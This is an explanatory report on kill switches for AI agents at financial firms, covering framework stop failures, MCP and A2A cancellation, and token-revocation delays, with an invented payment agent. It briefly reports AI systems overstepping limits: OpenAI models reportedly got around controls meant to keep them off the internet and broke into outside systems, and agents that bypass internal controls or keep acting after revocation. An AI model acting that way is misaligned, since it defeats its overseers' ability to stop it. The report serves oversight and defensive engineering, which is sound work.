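# Kill-switch testing for production AI agents in financial firms: time to revoke, test coverage and evidence

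## AI agents in a bank and the ways to stop one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and the software around the model carries it out on other systems. Banks use agents in payments, wealth management and other functions. An agent that misreads its task, or that an attacker has taken over, can send money or alter records faster than a person can follow, so a bank needs a way to stop it. A control for this purpose, commonly called a kill switch, sits outside the agent and stops it from causing further effects by halting its work, withdrawing its access, or both. An effect is a change outside the agent, such as a payment sent or a record altered.

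Whether a kill switch works depends on how the agent reaches the bank's systems and on what it has left running there.

### How an agent reaches a bank's systems

A production agent plans steps and acts through tools on a firm's live systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, distinguishes agents from chatbots by this ability to act. Agents also differ from conventional payment programs, which follow rules their developers fixed in advance and stop when an input falls outside them. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from OpenAI, which sells agents, gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked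 it to enter into a contract.

The model can send a payment only through the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model a list of tools and a description of each. A tool is often a wrapper around a programming interface that the bank already had, such as one for querying a database or submitting a payment. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request. The harness turns the request into a call and attaches a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that proves to a system that the agent may act. In a well-built deployment, the call then goes to a gateway, which sits between the agent and the tool and allows or refuses each call. If the gateway allows it, the tool runs and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step.

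Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that permission should be decided when the agent calls a tool. Their preprint reviews 89 sources and reports no experiment of its own, but the argument doesn't depend on one. They treat the model's choice of a tool as only a proposal, which something other than the model has to approve. This also makes an outside kill switch possible, because the bank can block the call at the harness, gateway or tool without the model's cooperation.

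Some gateways convert credentials as well as check them. South describes a gateway that accepts an agent's modern token and exchanges it for the simple key an older system requires. The older system never receives the agent's own credential, so cancelling that credential protects the system only if the agent has no other way to reach the system.

JPMorganChase's *Securing agentic AI* describes agents as operating on delegated authority, calling services on behalf of users or other systems. How a bank delegates that authority affects whether it can revoke it. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reported in June 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal, that some "digital employees" at financial firms have company logins. BNY, a large US bank, had one agent that wrote patches for software vulnerabilities and asked a manager to approve them, and another that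 validated payment instructions. A bank can shut out an agent that has its own login by closing that login. If the agent uses an employee's login, the bank cannot shut it out without also shutting out the employee. The bank also may not know which of them acted, since logs often record an agent's call exactly as they would record the user's own, as South notes.

An agent can also pass its authority on. It can start sub-agents, which are agents that take over part of the task, and Surapani and colleagues point out that these may have their own memories and credentials. It can also queue work for another program or schedule a job for later. South describes agents that carry out tasks hours or days after a person gave the instruction. In each case, work may be running, or waiting to run, that no longer needs the original agent.

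### An invented payment agent

This report's running example is an invented bank with an AI agent that handles payment exceptions, and all the figures are invented too. A payment exception is a payment the automatic system could not complete, perhaps because the account number is wrong or a reference is missing. The agent reads the failed payment, works out the likely correction and releases the corrected payment. It makes 2 payments a minute, averaging 4,000 euros each, so it sends out 8,000 euros a minute, or 480,000 euros an hour.

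The agent works through several gateways, including ones in front of the payment system and the customer records. It has one sub-agent, which looks up payees' details and holds its own credential. It also has one nightly job. During the day the agent lists payments that can wait, and at 02:00 the bank's scheduler starts a small program that sends them, using a credential the scheduler stores.

Surapani and colleagues sort such arrangements into five layers of authority. In this case, they are the clerk who assigns the work, the bank that configured the agent, the agent, the sub-agent, and the payment system. Authority should narrow from each layer to the next. A sub-agent that only looks up payees should not be able to release a payment. If it can, the bank has to be able to stop the sub-agent too.

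### What a kill switch is not

Several controls restrain an agent without stopping it, and people tend to call them all "kill switches". For the hypothetical agent, these controls differ mainly in what can still happen after they are used.

| Control | What it does | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Blocks one action, such as a payment above 10,000 euros | The agent submits the next payment |
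| Approval step | Holds one action until a person answers | The agent works on other payments in the meantime |
| Rate limit | Caps the agent at 2 payments a minute | Wrong payments leave at 2 a minute |
| Pause | Suspends the work and keeps its place | The work resumes, and the credentials stay valid throughout |
| Revocation | Withdraws the agent's authority, including its credentials and the authority it has passed on | Work already under way may finish |
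| Removal of the identity | Permanently deletes the agent's account | Jobs under other accounts may run |

Guardrails and approval steps both apply to single actions, but they catch different mistakes. In OpenAI's example, a guardrail on amounts would let the subscription renewal through because the amount was fine. Only a rule that sends new commitments to a person would hold it back. South recommends a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication for these approvals. The request goes to the person's own device, and the agent continues its other work until the answer arrives. This is sensible for a healthy agent but doesn't help with a compromised one, because the agent keeps running.

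A rate limit doesn't stop an agent either, but it reduces the damage a malfunctioning agent can do while a slow kill switch takes effect. If the invented bank needs ten minutes to stop its agent, the limit caps the damage at 20 payments, or about 80,000 euros at the average size. Without the limit, the agent could send far more.

The kill switch has to sit outside the agent because an agent might bypass or disable a control inside its own reasoning loop, as the trade publication TechTarget explains. A bank cannot rely on a hijacked agent to obey an order to stop, which is reason enough for this rule. The article also makes a broader claim, without evidence, that an agent able to ignore a stop command will ignore it. It describes circuit breakers too, which halt an agent automatically when some measure, such as spending, passes a threshold. A circuit breaker is a trigger for the kill switch,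 so the bank still has to check that the agent stops when the switch is triggered.

One button may both halt an agent and revoke its credentials, so the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI treats them as separate operations, because ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Suppose an attacker has copied the payment agent's token. The token still works if the bank pauses or ends the agent. Revoking the token shuts the attacker out, but a batch of payments that the agent handed over a moment earlier may still go through.

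### An agent that has ended and a job that has not

The nightly job is a harder test of these definitions. Suppose an attacker has manipulated the invented agent, and by late afternoon it has put 30 false payments on the list. At 18:00 an operator decides to shut the agent out and ends its process. The dashboard lists no running agent. At 02:00 the scheduler starts the job, which presents the scheduler's credential. The gateway accepts it, and by 02:04 all 30 payments, about 120,000 euros in total, have gone out.

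The agent's process ended within seconds, but the agent was not stopped by the definition of a kill switch given above, because its effects continued. The revocation was also incomplete, since the agent's authority to pay had passed to the job through the list. The time to revoke runs from the decision to revoke until the last effect under the revoked authority. In this case it was eight hours and four minutes.

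A workable test of whether a payment counts as the agent's is whether it would have left the bank if the agent had never acted. The 30 false payments would not have, so they count, even though the job that sent them was ordinary software doing what the bank's own staff had built it to do. One could object that this stretches the word "agent" too far, and the definition does need a limit. A nightly interest calculation that has nothing to do with the agent should keep running, and including it would make every revocation impossible to finish.

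If clerks used the same list as the agent, disabling the scheduler's credential at 18:00 would have blocked their legitimate payments as well as the false ones. OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest affected authority and then verify that downstream work is contained. Here, that would mean removing only the agent's entries from the list. The bank can do that only if it set up the list before the incident to record who added each entry.

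Removing the agent's identity would not have helped, because the job ran on the scheduler's credential. South nonetheless calls for removal when a bank suspects that an identity is compromised. In the white paper, South argues that revoking the current credentials is not enough, and that a formal deletion signal should remove the agent and its entitlements from every connected system. The concern is reasonable, because someone could issue new credentials to an account that still exists. The proposed signal is part of the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, a protocol firms use to create and remove accounts across many applications. The protocol's extension for agents was still experimental in October 2025.

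Surapani and colleagues are more careful about deletion. They give an agent's identity four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that a firm can withdraw authority without erasing the record of what the agent did. Suspending an agent before retiring it seems better for a bank, because suspension blocks the account at once and leaves investigators a name to search for in the logs and on the payment list. The bank can retire the agent when they have finished, but it should keep the audit records after the account is gone.

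### What US banks were doing in late 2026

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) reports that several large and mid-sized US banks are tightening the controls on their own agents because of an incident in July. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, exploited software vulnerabilities and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had tested the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Several banks then set up internal teams to check whether their own systems had similar weaknesses.

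The account of the banks' measures relies on unnamed banking and industry sources. Four sources said that banks are limiting what their internal agents can reach, for instance by separating them from critical systems. In the full text that Hindustan Times carried, four sources also said that banks are reviewing kill switches. Two said that banks are adding agents to their existing identity and access-management programmes, which control which systems each employee may use.

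Each of the remaining points comes from one source, possibly the same person each time: banks limit how long an agent can keep working, they limit how much work it can do, and they are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews in case they have to shut an agent down. The sources knew of no bank affected by such an incident. In the German version of the story, Reuters' *Insider*, they said more narrowly that no large financial institution had yet been the target of a similar attack. Neither statement rules out an incident that a bank did not disclose.

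The kill switches under review are meant to disconnect a malfunctioning or compromised agent from other systems and identify any processes it created. The invented bank had no way to identify those processes at 18:00. Three sources said that banks had tested, reinforced or extended some existing access controls as needed, and the backup processes are being tested, according to one source. But the story doesn't mention any drill of a kill switch or say how long a disconnection takes.

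A bank still needs such a drill even if it tested the agent before launch. Naresh Raheja, an independent risk specialist and former official of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that nobody identified during testing and validation.

The backup processes are part of business continuity planning, which has long used a recovery time objective, the longest time a firm will accept for a service to stay down after a disruption. Similarly, the revocation time objective is the longest time to revoke that a firm will accept for an agent. It is not abbreviated because continuity planners already use RTO for the recovery time objective. The invented bank needs both. The revocation time objective limits how long the agent's payments may continue after the decision to shut it out, and the recovery time objective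 limits how long failed payments may then pile up before clerks are repairing them by hand.

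## Stopping work that is already running

A bank's developers can build an agent's harness on an agent framework, a software library with ready-made functions for controlling a run (one execution of the agent's task). These functions can pause the run until someone approves an action, cancel it, or end it after a set time. An operator who clicks "reject" will assume that the action does not happen. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this kind of assumption on six widely used open-source frameworks and found that each violated it in at least one way.

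The July 2026 preprint's only author is an independent researcher in London who also built the repair it proposes. His main measurements are fairly easy to check because the test programs need no language model and he has made them available for review.

### What operators expect of a stop

Khan reduces the expectation to four conditions about gated actions, which are actions the firm has put under a control such as an approval step.

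1. Pause: no gated action of the run happens between the pause and the decision.
2. Reject: a rejected action never happens.
3. Resume: each action happens at most once.
4. Cancel or time out: once the caller has observed the stop, no further effect of the run lands.

Here, an action happens when the tool can no longer take it back by itself. For a payment, that is when the tool sends the request that makes the payment system move the money. A cancelled agent may therefore keep computing, or even preparing a payment, without breaking the fourth condition. The conditions also do not require anyone to reverse a payment that left before the stop.

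The frameworks do not formally promise any of this. Khan infers it from the names of the functions, from practitioners' guides and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which says the approval function is used to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". He calls this a mismatch between what operators assume and what they get, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide which gaps are bugs. Whether or not a gap counts as a bug, it is a problem for a bank whose procedures rely on a clerk being able to reject a payment.

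### Four failures in the payment agent

Khan's probes are very small workflows, each written to test one function. Ordinary program code stands in for the agent's steps, so a failure must come from the framework rather than a model's odd choice. A log records when each action happened and how often. Khan defined what would count as a violation before running each probe, so each result was a yes or a no. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

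The invented bank's agent can illustrate all four failures, again with invented amounts and times. Suppose a payment failed because a supplier's account number had changed. In a single step, the agent requests an update to the customer records with the new number, which a clerk has to approve, and a payment of 4,000 euros to that number. The framework pauses the update and shows the clerk the request, but runs the payment in parallel. By the time the clerk notices that the new number is wrong and rejects the update, the money has already gone to that account.

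The clerk could not have stopped the action by deciding faster. In every failing trace, the parallel action finished within the step that raised the pause, before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver a decision. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions still run during a pause. All 577 actions that were beside the approval in the same step went through. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval in its own branch did, and neither did any of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps. The approval step therefore holds back the actions the developer puts after it, but it does not pause the whole run, as the clerk had assumed it would.

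Resuming a paused run can repeat an action. Suppose an agent sends a supplier 4,000 euros and then, in the same step, pauses to ask a clerk to approve closing the case. When the clerk approves, some frameworks run the step again from the beginning, so the agent pays the supplier twice. A payment system that recognises duplicates would catch the second payment, but not every tool checks for repeated actions.

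Cancelling a run fails differently because the payment call may be in progress on a worker thread, which runs slow calls separately so they don't hold up the rest of the program. If so, the framework marks the run as cancelled, but the thread keeps running and sends the payment a few seconds after the dashboard has shown the agent as stopped.

Time-outs have the same weakness. Suppose the framework reports a time-out when a payment call reaches the bank's 30-second limit, but the payment goes through at 34 seconds. A clerk who sees only the time-out will assume the payment failed and send it again by hand. Payments that go through late, after a decision to revoke the agent's authority, also lengthen the time to revoke.

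### Results by framework

| Framework | Parallel action lands during the pause | Action repeats on resume | Cancelled call still lands | Action lands after a reported time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Only on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread; no result for asynchronous tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Only on a worker thread | Yes |
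| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Only on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step before the action | No result | Yes | No, but the report comes only after the action has landed |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action let a parallel action through. Khan leaves CrewAI out of that count because it asks for human feedback only after the tool has run. A bank could use CrewAI's feedback function to review payments but not to prevent them.

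The frameworks from LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI are better designed because they keep a record of completed work across a pause and do not repeat it on resuming. Both LangGraph versions restart the step, as LangGraph's documentation warns.

Whether a cancelled call still takes effect depends on how the developer wrote the tool. An asynchronous tool returns control to the framework while it waits, and the three Python frameworks with a result for such tools can interrupt it then. JavaScript cannot interrupt the equivalent code, so LangGraph.js fails even with asynchronous tools. An operator cannot tell from a dashboard which kind of tool the agent was using.

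OpenAI's framework does not allow its built-in time limit to be set on a tool that it could not interrupt, so the developer discovers the problem while building the agent. CrewAI avoids a violation only in a narrow sense, because it keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the action takes effect and then reports the time-out. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan tested a limit set in the surrounding program.

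Even the sound results apply only partly to payments, because the actions in the probes were log entries on the same machine. If the payment system has already accepted a request, interrupting the tool that sent it will not bring the money back.

Khan reports that by July 2026 maintainers had merged a fix for the case of a single pending approval and had closed three bugs in the handling of parallel approvals in January. A maintainer's own issue about several approvals pending at once was still open as a requested enhancement. Khan had also reported a separate fault to LangGraph, in which a crash at a particular moment causes the same step to repeat its outside effects on some machines but not on others. Several developers reproduced this fault, and maintainers or other contributors had proposed three fixes. His results apply to the versions he tested, such as LangGraph 1.2.7 and OpenAI Agents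 SDK 0.17.7. A bank on a later version should rerun the probes before relying on any result in the table, good or bad.

### How often the parallel failure happens

The parallel failure happens only when an agent requests two actions at once, and the probes do not show how often models do that. Khan therefore connected four models to LangGraph and ran each on three tasks, 100 times per task. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the consequential action went through during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. DeepSeek's chat model had none.

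This comes to about 18 percent, but it doesn't estimate how often a bank's agent would fail, because Khan chose the three tasks that drove the leak from a set of ten he had written. Over all ten tasks, GPT-4o requested a consequential action together with a harmless one in 14 percent of the runs in which it used the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 percent. Khan also built the workflow so that the approval sat on one branch and the consequential action on another. Every run in which a model requested both actions together then ended in a leak, which he says is close to what the mechanism predicts, so the 215 leaks measure how often models made that request on tasks that invited it.

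Models behaved differently on more realistic tasks. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches of tool calls that contained a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup. Claude never put two or more changes into one batch, but GPT-4o did in 9 of its 52 cases, which would be more dangerous for a bank than combining a change with a lookup.

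I would expect a payment agent to be more exposed than these conversations suggest.

When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs made up of two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying people about it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Releasing a corrected payment and telling the customer is the same kind of job. Making changes one at a time is also only a tendency of a particular model, so it may disappear when the bank switches to another model.

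Khan found 13 public reports of related failures on the frameworks' issue trackers, mostly from LangGraph users. Six concern repeated work, two concern cancellation and five concern parallel approvals. None of those five describes an action that went through while someone was deciding. He suggests that operators may not notice when this happens, which is plausible, but the parallel failure has no confirmed case outside his own tests.

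### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that if a framework lets several branches act in the same step, and an approval pauses only its own branch, then either the other branches wait, their actions can leak, or something outside the step's schedule has to admit each action. Making the branches wait is legitimate but slower. The invented agent makes only 2 payments a minute, so its bank could probably accept the delay from turning off parallel calls for any tool that moves money. This would not prevent late payments after a cancellation or time-out.

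Switching to more durable workflow software also solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so that a workflow can survive a crash. Temporal did not repeat completed work, but parallel actions still took effect during an approval, and some calls still took effect after a cancellation or time-out. Khan does not count these as broken expectations because Temporal's documentation does not imply that it would prevent them.

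His own repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs apart from the framework. A wrapper of about 20 lines around each tool submits every action to the gate and performs it only if the gate answers "release". Each submission carries the identity of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a mark showing whether the action needs approval. The gate then checks, in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
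2. If it has already released the same action, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, it releases it.

Unlike the gateway in the previous section, which could decide each call separately, SoundGate has to keep a record of what it has held, released and refused, because the four conditions depend on what happened earlier in the run. In the account-number example, the bank would mark both the record change and the payment as needing approval. SoundGate would hold both, and the clerk could reject them before any money moved.

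The number of the failed payment would work as the key, because it stays the same if the framework repeats the step. If the developer generates a new key for each attempt, the gate cannot recognise the repeat and the supplier gets paid twice. If two different payments share a key, the gate refuses the second, but someone will notice that error.

With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. The gate also blocked the failures that Khan had found in all six frameworks, although CrewAI had no approval step to repair. Formal checks of the gate's core logic found no violation of its safety rules, but they cover a model of the program. Extensive testing supports the match between that model and the code, but the match has not been completely proven.

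The gate adds little delay. A single check took a median of 53 microseconds on one machine. In 20 τ-bench conversations with the gate on, submitting, approving and releasing a change took a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3. The gate refused none of the 20 legitimate changes. A bank would probably want the version that saves each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash doesn't erase a cancellation. That version took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time a clerk needs to decide.

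If the gate goes down, the wrapper refuses every action. Khan considers this the right choice for irreversible actions, and it seems right for payments, but it makes the gate another system the bank has to keep running.

The guarantee holds only if every effect passes through the gate, so a single tool without the wrapper breaks it. Finding every such tool in a bank's code is likely to take longer than writing the wrapper. Khan also tested operating-system restrictions that let a tool's process connect only to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. These restrictions also block the tool from the payment system, so another process has to send the payment after it is released. His framework tests under this restriction used no outside connection, so they do not show that process sending a payment.

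The nightly job from the previous section would be easy to miss, because wrapping the agent's payment tool does not affect the scheduler's program. The gate could refuse the 30 false payments only if the nightly program also submitted each one to the gate under the identity of the agent's cancelled run. If the program submitted them under its own run identity, the gate would treat them as new work and release them.

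### Cancellation in the two agent protocols

A bank can wrap its own tools, but its agents may also call tools or other agents that someone else runs. To stop that work, the bank's system has to send a message. Agents can use tools on a server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and give tasks to other agents through Agent2Agent (A2A). In both protocols, a cancellation is a request that the other side may not fulfil.

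A June 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol's cancellation rules recommends, but does not require, that a server stop processing a cancelled request. The server may ignore the cancellation if the request is unknown, has already finished or cannot be cancelled. The work may also finish before the cancellation arrives. When a request times out, the side that sent it cancels it in the same way and stops waiting.

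Under the rules for replies, the server should not answer a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any answer that arrives anyway. If the request was for a payment that went through, the client may ignore the answer that confirmed it. After a cancellation, the bank therefore has to check the payment system's own records to find out whether the money left.

To cancel running work, the Model Context Protocol's Ruby software kit sends the tool a signal rather than forcibly ending its code, according to the kit's documentation page *Cancellation*. Long-running code can check for the signal and exit early, but a tool that never checks can run to the end. If the tool returns after observing the cancellation, the server withholds the response.

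For longer work, such as a batch of payments, a server can return a task identifier immediately and finish the work later. The June draft of the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension requires the server to acknowledge a request to cancel such a task but does not require it to stop the work. After the acknowledgement, the task may still show as "working" and may end as "completed". The draft also lets the client delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation, but a bank should not do so, because it needs the identifier to find out how the task ended. The protocol's new specification came out on 28 July, and in November 2026 the official *Tasks* overview still described cancellation as cooperative and "not always honored".

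A2A gives the caller even less information. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant for independent agents that may be opaque to one another, so the bank's agent may be unable to see what the other agent has started. It can still follow the task, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history. The protocol also has an error for tasks that the other agent cannot cancel.

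Vendors' documentation for the cancel operation is similarly cautious. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the operation in one of its services, the caller should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. The page does not guarantee that the task's effects will also end. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, the manual page for a command that sends such a request, notes that the agent may already have finished, in which case the command returns the finished state unchanged.

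*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that remote work may already have crossed an irreversible boundary, in which case no protocol can guarantee its cancellation. The preprint includes a small simulated test with no outside providers. In both runs that relied on cancellation alone, an action the agent had scheduled earlier still took effect. It also took effect when the issuing system had withdrawn the agent's authority but the receiving system had not yet begun to refuse it. Once the receiving system also refused the old authority, the late action failed, even after a restart.

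## Withdrawing an agent's access, and how long each method takes

Stopping an agent's run leaves its credentials valid, so a bank that no longer trusts an agent also has to withdraw its access. An operator usually starts this at the issuer, the system that creates the agent's credentials. The agent keeps its access until the gateways and other systems that receive its requests reject them, and much of the delay is the time the withdrawal takes to reach those systems.

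Many agents use OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to other systems. The issuer gives the agent a temporary access token and often a refresh token, which the agent can exchange for its next access token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs for access tokens. A self-contained token carries a signed statement of what its holder may do, so a gateway can check it without contacting the issuer, but the gateway then needs another way to detect a revocation. The other design is a reference that the gateway has to look up at the issuer each time, which lets it detect a revocation at the next call.

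### Disabling the agent's record

An operator can start by deactivating the agent's record at the identity provider, the service that manages a firm's accounts and often issues its tokens. This is meant to stop the agent from getting new tokens, but the ones it already holds may still work.

Okta, a large identity provider, includes a kill switch in its product for AI agents. According to its support page, the switch was a manual procedure in June 2026. An administrator had to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the associated authorization server, which issues the tokens. The agent could then get no new tokens, but its existing ones worked until they expired unless the administrator also revoked them.

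According to Okta's page on status types, deactivating an agent does not affect its credentials or linked applications. An administrator may therefore think a deactivated agent has lost access when it could still obtain tokens. Deleting the agent removes it from Okta but not from the platform it was built on.

Okta's switch did not trigger automatically on a policy violation or odd behaviour. Automatic triggers were on its roadmap, and until their release Okta told customers who needed a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a manual runbook. A bank's time to revoke would therefore include the minutes an administrator takes to disable three objects and revoke the tokens.

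By contrast, a 2026 marketing announcement from Okta says Universal Logout for AI Agents can "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent deviates from its task. But Okta's help page *Universal Logout revocations* says each application manages the tokens it issues itself. It is unclear whether Okta has added automatic triggers since June. Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party digest, lists none among its entries for September to November, but it shows only some of Okta's updates. A bank that uses the product should ask Okta, and then try the switch on a test agent.

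If the identity provider is down, an operator cannot disable the agent's record. The agent cannot renew its tokens either, unless the outage affects only the administrators' console.

### Revoking tokens at the issuer

RFC 7009 (Lodderstedt et al.) covers the next step, revoking the token. The agent's software sends the token to the issuer's revocation address with its own login details. The issuer checks those details, confirms that it issued the token to that software and invalidates the token. Status code 200 means the request succeeded.

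An operator can misread a 200 reply, because the issuer also sends it if the token was invalid to begin with. Someone who pastes half a token gets the same reply as someone who revokes the right one. A 503 reply is clearer. The client must assume that the token still exists, but may retry later.

The effect also depends on which token the operator revokes. The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. Revoking a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens that came from it, if the issuer supports cancelling them. Revoking an access token may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can then use it to get a new access token.

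The procedure also suits a user logging out better than an emergency, because the client that owns the token has to make the request. A bank's security team may not have the hijacked agent's token or login details, in which case it would need the issuer's own administrative tools. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard way for a security tool to ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. The proposal was still a draft in February 2026.

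A successful revocation may not reach every system immediately. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn of a propagation delay during which some servers have registered the revocation and others have not, but they don't say how long it lasts. Okta's support page doesn't either, so a bank should ask its provider for a figure and then take its own measurements.

A gateway that checks only signatures will treat a revoked token as valid until it expires. The signature proves that the issuer once approved the token, and revocation does not change that signature. API Evangelist (2026), a commentary site, writes that "you cannot un-sign bytes that are already in the wild".

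### Letting tokens expire

To withdraw access by expiry, the operator stops the issuer from renewing the agent's tokens and waits for the last one to run out. This method works even if the network between the issuer and the gateways is down, because each gateway needs only its own clock to tell that a token has expired.

If a bank cuts off an agent by refusing to renew its access token, the agent keeps its access until the current token expires. How long that takes depends on the token's lifetime and on when the bank acts. Suppose a payment agent sends 8,000 euros a minute, uses 60-minute tokens and requests a new one only when the old one expires. If the bank acts at a random moment, the agent keeps its access for 30 minutes on average and 60 at most. In that time it would send 240,000 euros on average and 480,000 at most.

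Many programs renew tokens early to avoid a gap, which raises the average time left on the token. If the agent replaces a 60-minute token after 45 minutes, the token it holds has between 15 and 60 minutes left, or 37.5 on average. The worst case is still 60 minutes.

If an attacker copied an earlier token, it may expire sooner than the agent's newest one. The bank should still plan for the newest token's expiry, because it rarely knows which token the attacker has.

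### Checking with the issuer at each call

A gateway can avoid waiting for a token to expire by checking it with the issuer at every call (introspection). A revocation then takes effect at the agent's next call, apart from any delay among the issuer's own servers. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026), which plans a comparison of identity systems, contrasts passive revocation by expiry with active revocation, which sends every request to the issuer, "at a cost".

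To check less often whether an agent still has access, a gateway may cache each result. If it caches results for five minutes and last checked just before the revocation, it can accept the agent for almost five more minutes. Delays from chained caches add up, so if the gateway checks with a regional service that has its own five-minute cache, it may accept the agent for almost ten minutes.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured revocation time in a research prototype. Its broker, a checkpoint in front of cloud systems, fetched the latest revocation status every 5 seconds and cached it for 5 seconds. The broker was rejecting every request within 2.6 seconds of a revocation on average, and within 5.2 seconds at most. The preprint attributes the upper limit to the polling interval plus network time. The average fits that explanation, since the next poll comes an average of 2.5 seconds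 after a revocation made at a random moment.

If the issuer is down, the gateway must either refuse every agent or accept tokens it cannot check. In 1,000 injected cases where the broker could not reach the revocation service, the prototype rejected all requests once its cache had expired. Refusing is safer for payments, but it means an issuer outage also stops healthy agents.

### Pushing revocations to the receiving systems

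The issuer can also notify gateways of a revocation without waiting for them to check. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security events to another, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines events such as session revocation. The sender signs the event, stores it in a queue and delivers it to a receiver, which verifies it, saves it and passes it on to the gateways. A receiver can instead collect queued events at intervals, but the interval then adds to the delay.

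In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) ran this process with Keycloak, an open-source identity server whose support for sending such events is still experimental. They found that a receiver can acknowledge and store an event while its gateways keep accepting the old authority, so the sender may get confirmation before the revocation is complete.

When everything works, revoking access with a pushed event takes as long as queueing the event, delivering it and passing it to the gateways. If the network is down, the event can't reach a gateway that is cut off, and that gateway can accept the token until it expires. A bank that relies on pushed events therefore still needs short token lifetimes as a fallback.

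*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes also sending the revocation event to the agent's side. A separate authenticator holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and destroys them when the identity provider reports a revocation. This would stop the agent from signing new requests, but the short-lived token it already has could still work until it expires. The proposal binds that token to the agent's key, which makes a stolen token harder to use elsewhere.

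Sub-agents make a revocation harder to deliver. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated ten bank agents, with authority passing from a user through a chain of three agents, and found that some operations still went through while the revocation was travelling down the chain. An offline agent may miss the revocation altogether. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, note that after the bank revokes a parent agent, an agent further down may still present a cached permission. They propose that the system carrying out an action check the whole chain of authority at that moment, which protects the bank even if the revocation never reached the agent.

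### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Another approach is to use a credential that stops working unless it is continually renewed. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes this for agents that start sub-agents. The parent agent produces a small signed message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds, and the sub-agent must include a recent one in every request. The receiving system checks the signature with a stored copy of the parent's public key and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age. To revoke access, the operator stops the parent, which stops the heartbeats.

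The longest delay is the heartbeat interval plus the grace period, which is the maximum age at which the receiving system accepts a heartbeat. Any difference between the sender's and receiver's clocks adds to this delay.

longest delay = interval + grace period + clock difference

With a 10-second interval and a 30-second grace period, the limit is 40 seconds, or 41 if the clocks differ by up to a second. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. With a 2-second interval, the measured delay was 7.8 seconds against a limit of 8. One stress test with a grandchild agent exceeded that limit, at 8.16 seconds. Deochake counts it as a pass, but a bank should leave some margin.

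The preprint reports a 90-fold improvement on OAuth by comparing a worst case of 40 seconds with that of a one-hour token that nobody revokes. Under the preprint's rule, a sub-agent with the latest heartbeat keeps its access for 30 to 40 seconds, or about 35 on average. A one-hour token has an average of 30 minutes left when the agent's access is withdrawn, so the average improvement is about 50-fold. Compared with a five-minute token, which the bank could adopt without a new protocol, the worst case improves only 7.5-fold.

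In a test with a real language model, Deochake shut down the agent coordinating five workers. With hour-long access tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. A worker given a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors kept trying, but all ten of its calls failed. The agents worked on software in a sandbox, and Deochake, the only author, works for the security vendor SentinelOne. An independent test on payment systems would be stronger evidence.

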